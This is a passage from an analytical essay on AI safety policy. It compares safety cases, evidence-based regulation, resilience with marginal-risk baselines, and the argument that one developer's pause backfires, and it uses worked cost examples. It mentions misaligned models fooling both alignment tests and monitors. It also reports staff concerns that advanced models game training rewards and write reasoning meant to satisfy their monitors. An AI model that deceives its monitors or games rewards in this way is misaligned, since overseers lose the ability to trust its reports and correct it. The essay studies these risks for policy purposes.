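- **Deference.** The system is too advanced for people to assess, but AI advisers with a good record judge it safe.

Anthropic has come fairly close to writing a safety case. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low but not quite negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe by acting on goals their developer did not intend (misalignment). A forum post, *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, called the report the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model.

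Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. Anthropic adds that if such misalignment existed, its precautions would be at least somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

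An argument with several layers is weaker if the layers can fail together. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is misaligned and a 20% chance that monitoring would miss its misconduct. If the two are independent, the chance of undetected misconduct is 1%. But a model that had fooled the alignment tests might fool the monitors too, and the chance could then be close to 5%.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. Yet they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or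 redacted the review but did neither.

The two conclusions are compatible. Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. That argument weakens with each more capable model, so Anthropic will need better evidence of control or trustworthiness to support the same conclusion.

The review also illustrates the main objection to requiring proof of safety. A regulator that required such proof could have rejected Anthropic's case and kept the models off the market, even though the reviewers who criticised the case thought the models were probably safe. Some of the best evidence comes only after release, too late for such a regulator to use. When METR reviewed Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it agreed that the risk was very low, but its confidence rested partly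 on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

Supporters of conservative assumptions can reply that a regulator could require less evidence of safety for weaker models and let developers release stronger ones in stages. A few weeks without an incident is weak evidence about rare disasters anyway. If nobody can make a convincing case that a very capable model is safe, supporters would take that as a reason to wait.

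Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there is a more basic problem: companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. She thinks the whole industry will eventually need shared technical standards.

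Publishing everything has drawbacks, though. In 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that the company had redacted a lot of the findings. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster too.

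That study gave METR far more access but didn't end the disagreement. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had also disputed the February version of the same argument. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

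METR and Anthropic can agree that the danger is improbable and still disagree about whether a warning threshold has been crossed. Under a voluntary policy, Anthropic's judgment determines what happens. People who want safety cases mostly object to that arrangement, and they could object even if they thought the danger was no more likely than Anthropic does.

### Restrictions that follow evidence

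A regulator who acts on guesses may restrict useful work and still miss the real danger. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Bommasani and 19 co-authors argued that scientific understanding should shape policy and that policy should help produce more of it. They proposed that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about safety, monitor harm after release and protect independent researchers. In 2024, many of them had suggested that governments write down in advance what response would follow if a particular ability or harm appeared.

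*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts sound predictions as evidence, along with harms that have already happened, so governments would not have to wait for a disaster before acting. The report notes that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive damage.

Others use the phrase less carefully. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds AI companies, called for policy based on "evidence, not existential angst". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s had also tried to delay regulation by calling for more evidence.

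Another objection is that the available evidence is biased, even if everyone is sincere. Companies hold much of the data and choose what to release. Researchers find it easier to study harms they can count, such as biased hiring decisions, than a gradual loss of trust. A harm that has never occurred leaves no record. A regulator who demands the same standard of proof for every danger will therefore neglect some of them, regardless of how serious they are.

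Casper and colleagues concluded that regulation should first aim to gather evidence. They listed 15 goals, including model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and found that none of the seven governments they examined had done all it could. Most of these rules would require developers to disclose information without limiting what they may build.

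Both papers recommend disclosure, independent research and monitoring. They disagree about what a developer may do before the evidence comes in, and the answer depends partly on how the harm would arrive. AI-enabled fraud tends to cause many small losses, so a regulator can react to the first thousand cases and prevent most of the rest, but an engineered epidemic might give no such warning.

How much caution an uncertain estimate warrants also depends on whether people can agree on what counts as good evidence. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, do part of the work of reaching that agreement. A scientific body could judge how strong the evidence for a danger is, but it would have no special authority to decide how strong that evidence must be before a government acts.

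People disagree about the evidence-based approach mainly because they disagree about how likely a harm is to come without warning. Those who think a severe harm is possible within months will find the approach too slow, while those who think severe harm is unlikely and that hasty rules tend to last will find it about right.

### Resilience and marginal risk

A third group would put less effort into deciding whether each model is dangerous and more into limiting the damage if one is. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. They call for resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, with society preparing for attacks and accidents whose exact form nobody can predict. They also make reducing uncertainty a leading goal of policy, as does the *Science* paper, which Narayanan signed.

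They distrust restrictions on models, and they give the example of phishing, in which a criminal writes an email that tricks someone into giving away a password. The email may look just like ordinary business correspondence, so a model can't reliably tell that it should refuse to write it. An email filter or a browser warning can stop the attack whether or not the criminal used AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think drastic restrictions could increase the danger. If only a few companies are allowed to build advanced AI, everyone depends on them, and a failure or theft at one affects far more people. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they warned against relying on "the false comfort of prediction" and said resilience matters for gradual, widespread harms as well as catastrophes.

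Resilience works only if people can recover or prepare in time. A bank can refund a stolen deposit, but a vaccine factory takes years to build, and a new model can reach millions of people in a day. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical forum post, argues that effects may arrive gradually and still differ from those of earlier technologies. It grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy, because slowing down defenders would help attackers.

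Restricting a model can also give people time to build resilience. Anthropic had models of its powerful Mythos class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. In the meantime, it offered them to selected partners for defensive work. In a public reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that many companies had used those months to secure their systems. This is the company's own account, but the method is sensible because a temporary restriction is much easier to defend when someone is using the delay to fix problems.

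Narayanan and Kapoor's approach fits well with marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and other researchers developed the idea in 2024 for models that anyone can download. If a model gives a would-be poisoner the same instructions as a library book, withholding the model doesn't protect anyone.

The choice of baseline can determine the result of the comparison. Suppose each new model makes novices 1.3 times as likely to succeed at a dangerous task as the previous model did, and a developer must act when the ratio reaches 2.8, the figure Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.

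| Model | Compared with the previous model | Compared with having no AI |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Second | 1.30 | 1.69 |
| Third | 1.30 | 2.20 |
| Fourth | 1.30 | 2.86 |

If the developer compares its models with having no AI, it must act on the fourth model. But if it compares each model with the previous one, it never has to act, however dangerous the models become. OpenAI avoids this problem in biology by comparing its models with the tools people had in 2021.

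A fixed baseline has the opposite fault. Once people can download a model as capable as the fourth one, nobody can take it back, and restricting a similar model does little good. A rival's model that runs only on the rival's computers is different, because the rival could still restrict it. If two developers each treat the other's model as part of the baseline, both can release a dangerous model and truthfully say they added no risk beyond that baseline.

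A developer could address this by including in the baseline only what nobody can withdraw, and by publishing the total risk as well as the added risk. Anthropic's policy since February 2026 partly provides for the second step. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the company's risk reports are meant to be candid about the total risk, even when a model adds little to what competitors already offer.

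This position depends largely on the size of the harm. If society can absorb the worst plausible attack, resilience is usually the better investment. If one attack could kill millions of people before anyone could respond, preparation is still worthwhile, but few people would want to rely on it alone.

### When one developer's caution backfires

In February 2026, Anthropic made a similar comparison about pauses when it dropped its promise to stop development. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reported that the company had hoped for an industry consensus about the risks and, without one, expected that pausing alone would help less careful rivals.

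Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted a board member who preferred responding flexibly over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow AI down without help from regulators. Anthropic said the new policy improved transparency and accountability, with regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside reviews.

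Whether caution backfires depends on how rivals respond. In the invented case, a dangerous model causes an expected $10.2 billion of harm, so a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous has an expected harm of $510 million. If safeguards would remove 90% of this, releasing the model with them would leave $51 million. Withholding the model would remove that too. But if its absence led a rival to release an equally risky model without safeguards, the expected harm would be $510 million again.

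Withholding therefore backfires if it raises the chance of the rival's release by more than ten percentage points. A release that would have happened anyway does not count toward that increase. Anyone who uses the backfire argument should say how much one company's pause would change another company's plans. Anthropic has not published such an estimate.

The argument is also much stronger against pauses than against safeguards. A filter that uses 1% more computing power is unlikely to send many customers to a reckless competitor. Anthropic kept its third level of safeguards under the new policy, and its experience with the Mythos models suggests that a leading company can sometimes tolerate a delay as well. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up a good part of a lead of several months.

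Critics of the new policy worried less about this reasoning than about how Anthropic could use it. Mowshowitz wrote that people had relied on the old promise when making important decisions, and that the new document is a plan the company can change whenever it likes. Anthropic issued three more versions by the end of May. Mowshowitz also thought it strange that Anthropic would recommend rules for the whole industry without firmly promising to follow them itself. If those rules are what safety requires, a company that does less is presumably not safe.

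Every developer can use the same excuse. If five companies each believe that the other four will carry on, none stops, even if all five would prefer to. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed the policy change and Anthropic's spending on AI that speeds up AI research among several signs that the company was racing. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. He argued that a company at the frontier has more influence over the rest of the industry, and pointed to Anthropic's support for California's SB 53.

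A rule that bound every developer would remove most of the argument for going ahead. Suppose a month's delay would cost one developer $300 million, including $250 million in business lost to a competitor. If both have to wait, neither can take the other's customers, and each loses only about $50 million. In June 2026, Amodei called for governments to have the power to block model releases, which fits his view that companies can't do this alone.

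A binding rule would have to cover the companies that matter, including those in other countries, and somebody would have to enforce it. Governments would still have to decide how cautious to be, and one that set the threshold too low would impose the mistake on everyone at once. But under such a rule, a developer that now says "we would stop if the others did" would have to say whether it thinks the danger is serious enough to stop.

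In the meantime, a developer could promise to pause at a stated level of danger if its main competitors agree to do the same and let outsiders check. If they refuse, the developer loses little by having made the promise. Its willingness to make the promise would also show whether it objects only to pausing alone or to pausing at all.

People who make the backfire argument can accept that danger is likely and that the harm would be large. Their disagreement with people who want safety cases is about the downsides of one company's restraint, which they think include whatever its rivals do next.

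### Doubts inside the companies

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, Axios had spoken to more than two dozen people who knew about the internal discussions. Some thought the problems could be solved, and others wanted the companies to stop training such models.

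Developers train AI models by rewarding them for passing tests. One main worry is that an advanced model can learn to get the reward without doing what the test was meant to measure. The other is that models increasingly conceal their reasoning. The most advanced ones reportedly produce explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them.

Two dozen sources are a small share of the staff of two large companies, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter, so the report is weak evidence of what a typical employee thinks. But these employees have seen models that no outsider can test, and their worries are specific enough for an investigator to check.

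If the employees are right about concealed reasoning, safety cases would be harder to write, because developers would lose some of their evidence for control and trustworthiness. Waiting for evidence of harm would also be riskier, since that evidence might not appear. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are* mentions a former OpenAI safety employee who wants the industry to bring in experts from nuclear engineering and aviation. It also reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, dismissed the fears as a distraction, though he said that laboratories whose models proved unsafe would have to close.

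Some staff suggested keeping future models for internal use. That would prevent misuse by customers, but Anthropic told Axios that a model isn't safe just because it stays inside the company. The company's staff would still give the model access to code and computers, and someone could still steal it. A policy that covers only public release would miss much of what these employees fear. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

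### Four answers for one model

Suppose a developer's tests of a finished model leave a 5% chance that the model has crossed a threshold for helping with biological weapons. As before, full safeguards would cost $200 million, and without them a dangerous model would cause an expected $10.2 billion of harm. The developer has no lighter safeguards to choose from. On these figures alone, full safeguards are worth buying when the chance is above about 2%, so the developer should buy them.

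| Position | What its supporters would do | Evidence that would change their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Show safety first | Hold the model back until the developer proves that the model is harmless or that the safeguards work | A pass on a good enough test, or a failed attempt by skilled outsiders to get round the safeguards |
| Follow the evidence | Require disclosure, monitoring and a trial with novices; restrict the model if the trial finds substantial help | A trial result, or signs of attempted misuse |
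| Resilience and marginal risk | Compare the model with what attackers can already download; spend more on disease surveillance and other defences | Proof that the model offers help they can't get elsewhere |
| Avoid backfiring | Add the safeguards and release the model; support a common rule on when to withhold | Rivals that agree to wait, or a lead so long that no rival could fill the gap |

A modest improvement in testing might be enough for someone who wants proof of safety but accepts a 2% chance of danger. If a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous and the new test wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, the test has to catch about two-thirds of dangerous ones for a pass to lower that chance below 2%.

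The evidence-based approach does better here than its critics might expect. Suppose that a dangerous model's harm would be spread evenly over three years, and that a six-month trial could determine whether the model is dangerous. Releasing the model during the trial would cause an expected $85 million of harm. The 5% chance of then having to pay $200 million for safeguards adds an expected $10 million. The total of $95 million is less than half the cost of buying the safeguards immediately.

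However, the advantage disappears if the trial takes longer than about 13 months, or if the result is unclear and the developer buys the safeguards anyway, which raises the total to $285 million. The Active Site trial lasted only about eight weeks, but it did not settle its main question. The calculation also assumes that the safeguards are ready to switch on when the result arrives. A careful supporter of this approach would want the developer to prepare them during the trial and agree on a date for them to start by default.

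Counting only marginal risk, the harm the new model adds, can reverse the decision even if the 5% estimate stays the same. If a model that people have already downloaded could be used to do 90% of the same harm, the safeguards would prevent only a tenth of the $10.2 billion. Their expected benefit would be $51 million, which doesn't justify spending $200 million. The safeguards would be worth their cost if the new model added at least about 39% of the harm. Testers would therefore have to give the downloaded model the same tests, with equally good tools, before anyone relied on the comparison.

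A developer worried about its rivals cares less about the price of these safeguards than about their effect on its competitive position. It would probably pay the $200 million if the safeguards didn't delay the release by much, but it would be much less willing to withhold the model for six months unless its competitors had to do the same.

People who want proof of safety could be persuaded to accept the release by a better capability test, and people who follow the evidence could be persuaded to restrict it by a trial that found substantial help for novices. But neither result would show what attackers can already download, which supporters of the marginal-risk test need to know, or whether a developer's rivals would wait.
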